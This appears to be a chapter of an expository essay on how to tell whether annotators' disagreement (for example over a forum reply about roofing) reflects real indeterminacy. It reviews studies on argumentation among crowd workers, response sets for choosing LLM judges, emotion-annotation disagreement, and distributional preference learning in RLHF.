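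Majority voting was right 58 percent of the time, and it stopped improving after three or four workers per sentence. Estimating each worker's reliability with a Dawid and Skene-style method raised accuracy to 64 percent. MicroTalk reached 84 percent within the same budget. A written rule already settled these questions, but an agent that only counted votes would have seen a stable split, and often a stable majority for the wrong answer.

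However, all 20 sentences in the test state that the person lived in the place, so the correct answer was always yes. A procedure that simply made people more likely to say yes would also have improved accuracy.

The experiments also show that people can be persuaded of the wrong answer. In an early prototype, bad arguments moved almost as many workers away from correct answers as good arguments moved towards them. The 84 percent comes from a version that kept only workers who wrote relatively complex justifications, since these workers seemed better at judging arguments.

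In another experiment, Drapeau and colleagues wrote some of the arguments themselves. Workers changed their answers 46 percent of the time after reading the researchers' arguments, compared with 20 percent after reading other workers' arguments. But the changes that followed the researchers' arguments were no more likely to be toward the right answer. If the agent's 20 annotators all changed their answer after reading one well-written message about the roofing reply, the agent would learn that the message was persuasive, but perhaps not much more.

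### When the people who disagree can talk

MicroTalk's workers couldn't reply to each other and could answer only yes or no. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) let people argue in a live chat and gave them a third option. They recruited 316 online workers for two tasks. The first was to judge whether 40 short Amazon reviews, on which five earlier annotators had split three to two, were sarcastic. The second was to judge whether a sentence states that someone lived or died in a place, with the official definition on the screen.

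Each experiment had four stages, which began an hour apart:

1. Workers classified ten texts alone and highlighted their evidence. They also predicted whether others would disagree, and why.
2. The software formed groups of three with one dissenter on each disputed text. Everyone had to explain their answer in the chat.
3. The groups discussed the text again. Each member then privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable", and said what had caused the disagreement.
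4. Members saw one another's final answers and explained why the dispute had or hadn't ended.

Some workers dropped out, so 102 of the 308 groups in the analysis had only two members, one on each side.

A dispute counted as resolved only if all members chose the same ordinary label. Of 136 discussions that began two against one, about half ended with the original majority's answer. In the rest, the group stayed divided or adopted the dissenter's answer.

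Schaekermann and colleagues then looked for features that predict resolution. The table shows their estimates converted into multipliers for the odds, so 0.5 means the odds are half as high.

| Comparison | Odds of resolution |
|---|---|
| All members call the case subjective, against none | × 0.12 |
| All members blame contradictory evidence, against none | × 0.23 |
| All members blame a fuzzy definition, against none | × 0.23 |
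| All members write equally much, against one writing nothing | × 0.23 |
| Two against one at the start, against one against one | × 0.51 |

We would expect vague questions to involve fuzzy definitions and contradictory evidence, so the first three rows suggest that people can recognise a vague question once they have argued about it. But workers named these causes when they gave their final answers, and some might have called a case subjective because they had just failed to convince two strangers. The causes that workers predicted before the discussion would be a cleaner test.

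The type of task made no significant difference, which is surprising because the sarcasm task had no definition to appeal to. Workers said that the definition of "lived in" had helped them settle disputes and that the lack of one for sarcasm had hindered them, but the statistics don't clearly support their account.

Schaekermann and colleagues measured accuracy on 25 sentences with official answers. Discussion improved workers' accuracy significantly. Two smaller control groups reconsidered their answers without discussion, and one of them also saw how others had voted, but neither group improved. This suggests that exchanging reasons mattered more than taking a second look or seeing the votes. However, the control groups had only 24 and 26 members, and the analysis left out anyone who switched to "irresolvable", which may have removed some of the hardest judgements.

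Experts with unlimited time can reach agreement much more often. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues asked three certified sleep technologists to sort 1,920 half-minute recordings into five sleep stages. The technologists disagreed about 29 percent of them. They then met to discuss 30 of the disputed recordings. They did not have to reach agreement and could call any recording irresolvable, but they agreed on all 30.

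Some of the original disputes had mundane causes. The technologists had displayed the signals at different scales, so the same pattern looked different to each of them, and some had gone through a recording more often than others. Discussion is a good way to find hidden context like this.

Another common cause was that one half-minute contained several stages. The researchers suspect that some of the difficulty came from having to put transitional states into a single category, because different parts of the brain can be in different states at once and a transition can take minutes. If so, the experts agreed on an answer in some cases where their categories didn't determine one. On these 30 recordings, one technologist's original answers matched the group's decisions no better than chance, although on the full set this person had agreed with the others about as well as they agreed with each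 other. This technologist may have learned a great deal from the discussions or may have given way in them, and the agreement doesn't show which.

### Context for some cases, discussion for others

Discussion takes time, and it can't supply facts that nobody in the group has. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) therefore identify what kind of uncertainty a case has before choosing a remedy. Each annotator marks a range of acceptable ratings on a scale instead of a single point. The average width of the ranges is the case's ambiguity score. "Ambiguity" here covers any uncertainty an annotator has about their own rating, so it includes vagueness as well as double meanings.

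To measure disagreement, let wᵢ and wⱼ be the widths of two annotators' ranges on a scale from 0 to 1, and let oᵢⱼ be the length of their overlap. Then

agreement of i with j = oᵢⱼ/wᵢ − wⱼ

The first term is the share of i's range that j also accepts. The second term corrects for chance, because a wide range overlaps with almost any other. The disagreement score reverses the sign of the total, so higher numbers mean more disagreement. The table below shows the score, averaged over pairs of annotators, for three imaginary panels of 20 who rate how abusive the roofing reply is.

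| Ranges | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 accept 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.10 | −0.90 |
| Eleven accept 0.75 to 0.85, nine accept 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.38 |
| All 20 accept 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.40 |

The second panel is split into two firm camps, while the members of the third all agree that the same wide range of ratings is acceptable. The two panels have almost the same disagreement score because agreeing on a wide range lowers the score only slightly. An agent also needs the ambiguity score to tell the panels apart.

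If a case's ambiguity score is above a threshold, Chen and Zhang add context. If its disagreement score is above a threshold, a new group discusses the case and writes a general guideline for similar ones. In Chen and Zhang's simulation, cases that exceeded both thresholds got context first, because earlier work suggested that discussion often fails when people don't know enough about the case.

They tried the two remedies, context and guidelines, on 50 pairs of words, which annotators rated for relatedness, and on 50 Wikipedia comments, which annotators rated for toxicity. The context for a pair of words was an example sentence for each word, and the context for a Wikipedia comment was the comment it replied to. New annotators then rated every case with the context, and others rated every case with the guidelines.

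| | Word pairs | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in ambiguity after context, most ambiguous 10% | 21.4% | 25.7% |
| Fall in disagreement after guidelines, most disputed 10% | 22.2% | 11.2% |

Each of these groups contains only five cases. Extreme scores also tend to move towards the average when measured again, so part of the fall might have happened anyway. But new annotators also rated the same cases with the other remedy, and the corresponding scores didn't fall significantly, which makes chance less likely to explain the whole fall.

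When every case received context, average disagreement rose by 2 to 4 percent, though not significantly. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also saw more disagreement when they added context. Guidelines made the most disputed word pairs significantly more ambiguous, perhaps by drawing attention to meanings that annotators hadn't considered. Choosing a remedy for each case lowered both averages in the simulation, but not significantly.

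Even a large fall in disagreement wouldn't necessarily show that the question had a determinate answer all along. Under one of the new guidelines, statements about policies, not people, aren't toxic. A forum could adopt a similar rule for comments about a member's work, and annotators who took the roofing reply as a joke about the roof would then agree that it is harmless. But the forum would have chosen one way to make "abusive" more precise, so their agreement wouldn't show that the word's meaning had already settled the case. Showing annotators the parent comment doesn't change what "abusive" means.

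Disagreement counts as persistent only if the instructions are clear. If any new rule counts as clarifying the instructions, almost no disagreement will persist. The agent should therefore ask annotators on both sides whether a proposed guideline expresses what they already understood the question to mean. If one side says the guideline changes the question, any later agreement is about the new question.

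### Reasons or pressure?

People sometimes agree because they want to get along or finish sooner. Psychologists use the term "groupthink" for the tendency to suppress doubts and go along with a group. Workers in the 2018 experiment also had a financial motive to agree. Schaekermann and colleagues offered a bonus of 50 cents for each disputed case on which the whole group chose the correct answer, so one dissenter could cost everyone the bonus. "Irresolvable" could be the correct answer, which reduced the pressure to pick an ordinary label, but the bonus still required everyone to vote alike.

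Schaekermann and colleagues conclude that their procedure discouraged groupthink, because groups didn't adopt the initial majority's answer significantly more than half the time. This result shows that dissenters didn't always give in, but not how many of those who changed their minds did so for good reasons. There is also no particular reason to expect a group without social pressure to side with its majority exactly half the time.

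Their other results are more reassuring. Groups in which one person wrote much more than another were more likely to agree, and when they agreed, they were also more likely to be right. The agreement could be a sign of domination, but perhaps one member had understood the official definition and explained it to the others.

A group's failure to agree is also hard to interpret. The participants were strangers who talked by text chat in sessions of about 15 minutes, and some complained that their partners gave one-word replies. The sleep technologists might have settled many of the disputes that these groups left open.

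An experiment that varied how groups start would help. Suppose a share p of people privately call the roofing reply abusive. Among random groups of three that contain both views, the share with a majority for "abusive" is

3p²(1 − p) / [3p²(1 − p) + 3p(1 − p)²] = p

If every dissenter gives in, 55 percent of these groups will therefore agree that the reply is abusive and 45 percent will agree that it isn't. Each group will think it has settled the question, but the groups will disagree with each other just as the individuals did. The agent can't detect this from one unanimous group, such as the three sleep technologists. It needs many groups for the same case, half with two people who say yes and one who says no, and half with the reverse.

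Members should answer privately before the discussion and again a month later, when they should also judge a similar new comment. Some groups should get more time and a trained moderator. Pay should not depend on what a group concludes.

| Explanation | Groups with opposite starting majorities | Private answers a month later | More time and help |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side has a decisive reason | reach the same answer | mostly stay changed | little effect |
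| Social pressure | follow their majorities | many change back | little effect |
| Too little time or skill | often fail to agree | mostly as before | more groups reach the same answer |
| No determinate answer | fail to agree, or settle on different answers | vary from group to group | still no common answer |

The agent could also include two kinds of test question. The first kind divides people initially but has a known answer, like the sentence about President Bush. Groups that can't settle these questions probably lack time or skill. The second kind has no determinate answer. For example, the rules for Fine's invented word "nice" leave open whether 14 is nice. If groups keep agreeing that it is, or that it isn't, then their agreement about the roofing reply is only weak evidence of a determinate answer.

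Groups can reach different answers because their members give in to pressure or because the question has no determinate answer. If members are giving in, the starting majorities should predict the groups' answers, and agreement should weaken once members are alone. If the starting majorities don't predict the answers, and members still accept their group's reasons a month later, the groups have found several stable ways of drawing the line. That is probably the best evidence of indeterminacy that discussion can provide.

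## Letting annotators give several answers or none

Group discussions take a lot of time. An agent can also ask each annotator whether more than one answer would be reasonable, but the 20 annotators' form had only two boxes, "yes" and "no". Someone who thought either answer about the roofing reply was fine still had to tick one, and the agent stored that tick the same way as a firm opinion.

A forced-choice question requires exactly one answer. The alternative is to let annotators tick every answer they consider reasonable, which gives a response set. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues study what goes wrong when a forced choice is used in place of a response set. An earlier version of the paper was called *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*.

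### From a response set to a single tick

Their model has three stages. Each annotator starts with a stable response set, the answers they would consistently endorse if they were careful. They may slip, so the set they report can differ from the stable one. If the form is a forced choice, they then have to pick one answer from the reported set. In symbols,

O = F(Eθ)

For a yes-or-no question there are three possible response sets: only yes, only no, and both.

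- θ lists the share of people who have each stable response set. This is what the agent wants to know.
- E is the error matrix. Each entry is the probability that someone with a given stable set reports a particular set. If nobody slips, Eθ is just θ.
- F is the forced-choice matrix. Each entry is the probability that someone who would report a given set picks a particular answer from it.
- O lists the share of people who pick each answer, which is all that a count of votes can estimate.

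Suppose nobody slips, and people who accept both answers toss a fair coin. Then the share who pick "yes" is the share who accept only yes plus half the share who accept both. Two very different populations can produce the same votes:

| | Accept only yes | Accept only no | Accept both | Pick yes | Pick no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps | 55% | 45% | 0% | 55% | 45% |
| Mostly open | 10% | 0% | 90% | 55% | 45% |

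In the second population, nobody thinks that "no" is the only reasonable answer, yet 45 percent of people pick it. The same votes would fit if the share of people who think both answers are reasonable were anywhere between 0 and 90 percent. Slips could also produce these votes, so the formula covers all three explanations of the earlier 60/40 split.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that, if annotators make no mistakes, O determines θ only when the form is fully specified, meaning that it has a separate option for every response set that people might have. For a yes-or-no question, adding "both" is enough, provided people are told to choose it whenever both answers would be reasonable. For longer lists, tick boxes are more practical, because three labels can form seven response sets and four can form 15.

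The model assumes that E and F are the same for everyone, which is probably wrong. One annotator may always say "no" when in doubt because he doesn't want to get anyone banned, while another always says "yes" to be on the safe side. If the agent asks them again next month, they will repeat their answers and look like members of two firm camps, although each accepts both answers. Repeating a forced-choice question therefore won't identify people who find both answers acceptable if they break ties by habit.

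### How forced choices favour the wrong judge

Guerdan and colleagues study language models that rate the output of other AI systems, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. To choose a judge, developers usually collect human ratings for a sample of cases, reduce them to one label per case, and pick the model that agrees with those labels most often.

Choosing a judge by how well it matches forced-choice labels can go wrong if people and models break ties differently. Suppose everyone accepts both "yes" and "no" as answers to whether certain sarcastic comments are abusive, but 80 percent pick "no" when they have to choose. One candidate judge also accepts both answers and usually picks "yes". Another accepts only "no". The second judge matches the majority label better, even though the first accepts the same answers as the people. If the forum wants to review every comment that at least half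 its members could reasonably call abusive, it needs to review these, but only the first judge would flag them.

The final version of the study covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. Guerdan and colleagues report that the judges selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31 percent worse than those selected with response sets, though the typical gap was smaller.

"Worse" here seems to refer to decision consistency, which measures how often a judge makes the same decision as people about whether to allow or suppress a text. The people's decision depends on how the share who include "toxic" in their response sets compares with a cut-off, such as one half. Guerdan and colleagues treat the cut-off as a policy choice. The earlier version's headline loss of 34 percent matches a relative fall in consistency from 84 to 55 percent.

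The result depends on people's response sets, which the researchers had to assume in the earlier version. They used Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments in which the recoverable answers were "very toxic", "toxic", and a merged category for "not toxic" and "hard to say", so they assumed a probability, β, that someone in the merged category would also have accepted "toxic". The table gives the decision consistency of the judge that each method selected out of five.

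| Assumed β | Selected by agreement with majority labels | Selected by closeness to response sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 55% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 42% | 96% |

The usual method did better when β was low, and response sets did better when it was high. At β = 0.4, someone who didn't choose "toxic" still counts as 40 percent likely to accept it. A comment therefore reaches the cut-off of one half when only about a sixth of people chose "toxic", since 1/6 + 0.4 × 5/6 = 0.5, so a judge that flags almost everything will score very well. Mistral Small, one of the five judges, had a consistency of 6 percent at β = 0 and 100 percent at β = 0.4, as we would expect from a judge that flags every comment.

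These figures come from a smaller experiment than the final one, so we can't use them to estimate the typical gap, but they make it hard to treat "up to 31 percent" as a general effect of forced choice. There is stronger evidence that the best judge can change with the response sets, which we can't see from forced-choice answers alone.

Collecting response sets may also save money. In the earlier version's simulations, judges selected using one rating per case on a fully specified form were about as good as those selected using three on a forced-choice form. But the simulated populations were equally likely to have any mix of response sets, so many people accepted several answers. The saving would presumably be smaller on a forum where most comments are obviously harmless.

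### When both answers count as correct

Ambiguous or vague instructions can leave a case with more than one correct response. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* that a system should then get credit for any of them.

One example is the question of whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American annotator might take "Cheesehead" as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team and answer "no". A Dutch annotator might know the word as a slur from the Second World War and answer "yes". The valid response set of a case contains every answer that is correct on at least one reasonable interpretation, so here it contains both.

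However, if we learn that William is wearing a Packers shirt and that his best friend is speaking, the answer is fairly clearly "no", so we shouldn't call this case undetermined. A valid response set can contain two answers because context is missing or because the concept doesn't settle the case. This distinction matters less to Guerdan and colleagues because the systems they test have only the written instructions. An agent that can ask questions should first supply the context, then see whether people still tick both answers.

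Scoring against a single label can make a system look worse than it is when some cases have several correct answers. Suppose a system matches the majority label on 75 of 100 comments, and we know that 20 of the 100 have two correct answers, but not which 20. Anywhere from none to 20 of the 25 mismatches may be correct, so the true score is between 75 and 95. If we know which 20 comments have two correct answers, and only eight of the mismatches are among them, the range shrinks to between 75 and 83. Guerdan and colleagues call the first range a prevalence bound and the second a partition bound.

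One way they suggest to find the 20 is to pick the comments with the lowest agreement. This brings back the problem that a comment may have low agreement only because people often misread it. The scoring rule is also very lenient because it treats each case separately. A system that called the milder roofing reply abusive and the harsher one harmless would be marked right both times, although no admissible way of drawing the line allows that combination.

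Rewriting the instructions until only one answer is possible doesn't necessarily help. Guerdan and colleagues imagine a guideline that counts a comment as derogatory if it contains a word from a fixed list. Every comment then has one correct label, but if the list is poor, the labels won't reliably show which comments are derogatory.

### Unclear, don't know and blank

Besides "both", a forced choice rules out "I don't know", "unclear" and giving no answer. An annotator might want to do any of these, and the agent should respond differently to each.

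| Answer | What the annotator probably means | What the agent can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Both | either verdict would be reasonable | ask for a reason for each |
| Don't know | I would need to know something else | find out what, and supply it |
| Unclear | I can't make sense of the comment or the question | show the thread or reword the question |
| No answer | nothing we can rely on | count it as missing |

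People won't keep to these meanings unless the form explains them. If "unclear" is the only alternative to answering, annotators will use it for all four, and the agent will have replaced one merged category with another.

*The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) examines GoEmotions, a dataset in which 82 annotators could label texts with any of 27 emotions or "neutral", or mark them as very unclear instead. They chose "very unclear" in 3,411 of 211,225 annotations, or 1.6 percent. Among annotators with at least 100 annotations, the rate ranged from zero to about 12.6 percent.

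So an "unclear" may reflect the annotator as well as the text. These rates aren't adjusted for which texts each person received, and someone with a difficult batch would have had more reason to opt out. But annotators also differed in how many emotions they ticked, and for this Öhman and colleagues compared each annotator with others who had judged the same texts. Half of the annotators were within about 0.1 labels of the others' average, while one ticked nearly two extra labels per text. A "both" is much weaker evidence when it comes from someone who ticks everything than from someone who rarely gives that answer.

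Blanks can distort measured agreement even more. Öhman and colleagues also analyse 1,677 passages from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, which three research assistants labelled with up to three emotions each. One assistant named an emotion in only 184 of the passages. This assistant's agreement with one of the other two was 0.08 over the whole book, on a scale from 0 to 1, but 0.39 on those 184 passages, so much of the apparent disagreement came from empty fields. The other two assistants also agreed more on the 184 passages (0.49 against 0.38), which suggests that these were easier than the rest and that 0.39 is too high as an estimate for the whole book.

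Once an agent has reduced the answers to vote shares, it can't recover what each annotator answered, or whether they answered at all. Suppose three people judge whether a passage expresses fear and anticipation. In one record, Ann ticks both emotions, Bob ticks only fear, and Carl ticks "no emotion". In another, Ann and Bob tick fear and Carl ticks anticipation. In both records, fear gets two votes out of three and anticipation gets one. The shares are also the same if Carl leaves the form blank in the first record and the agent counts this as a "no" to both emotions. Öhman and colleagues give a similar example.

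Individual annotators' records can show whether two labels are alternatives or apply together. In the Hemingway data, when the first assistant chose fear, another assistant chose anticipation 1.52 times as often as usual. Yet each assistant chose both labels for the same passage less often than expected by chance, so they seem to have treated fear and anticipation as alternative readings. Anger and disgust also coincided more often than expected by chance when one assistant chose anger and the other disgust, but in this case each assistant also tended to choose both labels together.

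An annotator who ticks both "anger" and "disgust" means that the passage expresses both. But if they tick both "abusive" and "not abusive" for the roofing reply, they presumably mean that neither verdict would be a mistake, not that the reply is both. This is close to what a supervaluationist would call a truth-value gap, as one person sees it. The form should make clear whether ticking several answers means that they all apply or that any of them would be acceptable.

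### People who can't decide

Sometimes an annotator fully understands a question and still doesn't want to choose, especially when the question is moral. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Indecision Modeling*, with an online survey about which of two hypothetical patients should receive an organ. They turned theories from philosophy, psychology and economics into formal models of when people are indecisive. Roughly, someone may be undecided because the options are too similar in value, because of how good or bad both of them are, or because each is better in a different respect.

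An agent can try to find out why a person can't choose by changing the options slightly. Suppose a person can't choose between a younger patient and one with more children to support. If the two seem almost equal to this person, making the younger patient a year younger should settle the choice. If the person has no settled way to weigh age against children, one year will probably make no difference. A learner that records every refusal to choose as "equally good" will wrongly predict that any small improvement settles the choice.

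The same test works for the roofing reply. If an annotator can't decide whether to delete it, the agent can show a slightly harsher version. If they immediately say "delete", the original was close to a threshold they already had. If they remain undecided through several harsher versions, they have a wide borderline region, or two values they haven't yet weighed against each other.

### Does an easy way out invite laziness?

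Annotators who earn a fixed amount per comment have a reason to tick "unclear" and move on. They can also tick "both", which is never wrong in the way "yes" or "no" might be. If many of them do this, the agent will mistake their boredom for a sign that the question has no determinate answer.

Forced choice doesn't prevent laziness, because a bored annotator can tick "no" just as quickly, and that answer then looks like a considered one. Luke Guerdan suggests in his notes to the paper's code that response sets may be less work for simple questions, since annotators no longer have to agonise over a tie, but more work when the list of options is long. He says this needs more research.

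He also argues that even hasty response sets are useful for ranking judges, because errors in the human ratings affect every judge's score. Simulations in the earlier version support this, since the errors affected the choice of judge less than forced choice did, even when 30 percent of people reported the wrong response set. But the errors don't cancel out when an agent is deciding whether one comment is undetermined, because it isn't comparing judges. Guerdan recommends attention checks and a model of annotators' errors wherever the absolute numbers matter.

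Clear cases make good attention checks. Suppose 5 percent of annotators tick "both" for an obvious threat, and 40 percent do so for the roofing reply. If the 5 percent tick "both" whatever they see, then (0.40 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 37 percent, of the remaining annotators really accept both answers for the roofing reply. The correction fails if lazy annotators recognise the threats and tick "both" only when a comment would take some thought.

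The agent can deal with that by making "both" and "don't know" as much work as any other answer. Anyone who ticks "both" could write one sentence in favour of each verdict, and anyone who ticks "don't know" could say what they would need to know. The agent can also use these sentences to work out which context to supply. As in VariErr, the annotators could reassess their own sentences a few weeks later.

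Removing everyone who often opts out would be too hasty, because a person who answers rarely may still answer well. Öhman and colleagues report that leaving out the assistant who labelled only 184 passages slightly reduced the accuracy of the models trained on the data, with every training method they used.

An opposite worry is that "both" hides leanings. Someone might accept either verdict but think "abusive" is the better one, and the forum would lose that information. The agent can avoid this by asking annotators which answers are reasonable and which one they would pick if they had to. Together, the two responses also show how people who accept both answers break the tie. Suppose 55 percent of annotators pick "yes" and 45 percent pick "no", and that 60 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second accept both answers. Then the share of all annotators who accept both is 0.55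 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.8, or 69 percent.

According to Guerdan's notes, about 100 such pairs are enough to reconstruct response sets for an existing forced-choice dataset with reasonable accuracy. That may be enough to compare judges across a whole dataset, but it is risky for a single comment. In the model, the matrix F can differ from case to case, and so can the link from a person's forced choice back to their response set. People who call a threat abusive rarely think "not abusive" would also be reasonable, but people who call the roofing reply abusive may often think it would be. Averaging over both kinds of comment would make the threat look less clear-cut than it is and the roofing reply more clear-cut, so the agent should collect response sets directly for disputed comments.

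## Learning a range of preferences instead of one score

Chatbot developers often ask annotators which of two responses to the same prompt is better, instead of asking them to label each response. The developers use these answers to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot then learns to write responses that score highly. A comparison without a "tie" option is a forced choice, so it can't record that an annotator found the two responses equally good. The reward model loses even more information by merging everyone's choices into one score per response.

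### How comparisons become a score

The standard method uses the Bradley-Terry formula. If responses a and b have scores u(a) and u(b), the probability that an annotator prefers a is

P(a over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives 50 percent, 0.2 gives 55 percent, and 2.2 gives 90 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. If 11 of 20 annotators prefer a and there is no other data, the best-fitting gap is 0.2. That makes sense if all 20 found the choice difficult, but the gap is the same if 11 strongly prefer a and nine strongly prefer b.

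*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses what happens when choices depend on hidden context, meaning information that the reward model doesn't receive. The utility of an option a is u(a, z), where z is the hidden context. z could be who the annotator is, which goal they had in mind, a fact that only they know, or a momentary error. The reward model has to give each option one score for all values of z.

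They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, these scores rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average probability that it wins a comparison with another option.

The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins matches its actual number (apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite). Suppose a wins more often than b overall, but a's score is no higher than b's. The formula then predicts that a does no better than b against any third option, and that a wins at most half of its comparisons with b. So a's predicted total can't be higher than b's, which contradicts the actual totals.

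*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the rule with five people's favourite colours. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. If everyone compares every pair, red wins seven times, blue six times and green twice. Red therefore gets the highest score, although three of the five people like blue best. Blue would also beat each other colour in a majority vote, which makes it a Condorcet winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists failing to choose such winners as a known fault of Borda count.

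Red wins because nobody ranks it last. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), Borda count tends to favour compromises over responses that polarize people. But *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs a case in which Borda count doesn't choose the compromise, an option that never comes first on any single question but has the highest total utility. Real reward models only approximate Borda count, since they learn from a sparse sample of comparisons and have to generalise to new responses.

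### The students who need financial aid

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather see something else.

Suppose 80 percent of users lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing the information, because it wastes a little of their time, and the other 20 percent gain 10 units. The average gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or 1.2, so showing the information does more good than harm. But 80 percent of comparisons favor omitting it, so the reward model scores showing it about 1.4 points lower than omitting it. RLHF then trains the chatbot to leave it out.

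The comparisons would be the same if the low-income students gained only 2 units each. The average would then be −0.4, and the company would be right to leave the information out. The two policies are equally good when the gain is 4, and the company can't learn from more comparisons whether the real gain is above or below that.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that every method that learns only from comparisons has this problem. Even with unlimited comparisons, there is some population for which the method fails to rank the options by their average utility. Their proof uses two options, a and b, where a is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, half the people gain 3 from b and half lose 1, so b's average is 1. In another, half gain 1 and half lose 3, so b's average is −1. In both populations, half the people prefer a and half prefer b, so the method receives the same comparison data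 and must give the same ranking, which is wrong for at least one of them.

If hidden context only adds random noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every option, then under mild conditions the scores still rank the options by average utility. Annotators who are equally careless about every option therefore need not distort the ranking. But when hidden context affects some options more than others, the scores can fail to rank them by average utility, even if the majority always prefers the option with the higher average. The table below adapts an example from the proof.

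| Option | Utility | Average utility | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for 40% | 6 | 60% |
| B | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 25% |

Option A beats each of B and C 60 percent of the time, but B gets the highest score because it beats C 90 percent of the time. If the developers had left C out, A would have come first. So the ranking of two responses can depend on which other responses the developers included.

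Average utility may not always be the right goal. Borda count in effect replaces each person's utility for an option with the option's percentile in that person's own ranking, so very strong feelings count for little more than moderate ones. This works against the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. For example, a forum that added up reported hurt would give the most influence to whoever claimed to be hurt the most.

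The company could ask students to rate the information instead of comparing it with something else. A model that fits ratings by least squares converges on the average rating, which would be 1.2 if all students were honest and used the same scale. The company could also record response times. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that adding these to people's choices can make the reward parameters identifiable again. Presumably people decide faster when the difference matters more to them, but bored annotators also answer quickly.

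### Reasons to misreport

Annotators can sometimes get a better result under Borda count by misreporting their preferences. In the colour example, suppose two of the three people who like blue best still rank it first but claim to prefer green to red. Red then wins five comparisons and green four, while blue still wins six and now has the highest score.

Annotators can also gain influence by exaggerating their preferences. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), when annotators' choices are partly random, the trained system's behaviour depends on how intense their reported preferences are. Someone with a slight preference might honestly choose a response 60 percent of the time, but could have more influence by choosing it every time. This person would seem to have a firm view to an agent looking for indeterminacy, even if they thought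 either answer was reasonable.

### From a score to a distribution

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the model gives each option a range of possible utilities instead of one score. In its mean-and-variance version, the range is a bell curve with centre μ(a) and standard deviation σ(a). When an annotator prefers a to b, the loss, which training tries to reduce, is

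loss = −log Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. The expression after "−log" is the probability that a utility drawn from a's curve is higher than one drawn from the other curve. The loss is therefore small when the model gave a high probability to the annotator's choice.

Comparing only one pair of options can't show how wide their curves are, because an even split could come from centres that are close together or from wide curves. Comparisons with other options help distinguish these explanations. Suppose a good response has its centre at 2 and a bad one at −2, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. A response centred at 0 with the same standard deviation would almost never beat the good one and almost always beat the bad one. With a standard deviation of 4, it would beat the good one 31 percent of the time and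 the bad one only 69 percent of the time. A response with results this inconsistent therefore gets a wide curve.

The categorical version learns a probability for each of a set of evenly spaced utility values, so it can represent two opposed camps as two peaks. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bell curve has only one peak. The mean-and-variance version would therefore place the most likely utility halfway between the camps, where there may be nobody.

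This spread would remain even with unlimited data, unlike the uncertainty from having too few answers. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) makes the same distinction for annotators' labels.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also define a measure for a whole dataset:

r² = variance of the options' means / (variance of the options' means + average variance within options)

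If the means have a variance of 3 and the average variance within an option is 1, r² is 0.75. They attribute the remaining quarter of the variation to hidden context.

They first tested the method on artificial data in which the options were numbers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility was the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, it was either twice the number or zero, depending on a coin toss hidden from the model, so every option's average utility equaled its number. The standard scores closely followed the Borda count, which ranks option 0.9 level with option 0.4 because each wins half its comparisons. The distributional models correctly gave the options above 0.8 a high variance.

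### Helpful answers and harmless ones

The second test used real conversations from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. Annotators had chosen the more helpful response in some pairs and the less harmful response in others. If a developer combines the two sets without recording the goal behind each comparison, the goal becomes hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models on each set separately and on both together.

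| Training data | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmless | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² is lowest for the combined data, as we would expect if the method detects the mixture of goals. But the two versions give very different values for the same data. An r² of 0.53 can come from mixed goals in one version and a single goal in the other, so an agent can't treat any particular value as a sign of mixed goals.

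The researchers had also made the goal harder to infer by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite goal. In the original data, the prompts revealed the goal, because the harmlessness comparisons mostly came from prompts that people had written to provoke bad behaviour. When GPT-3.5 used the same goal as the original annotators, it agreed with them only 63 percent of the time. The experiment shows that the method can detect a large conflict that researchers have deliberately hidden, but not how well it finds naturally occurring ones.

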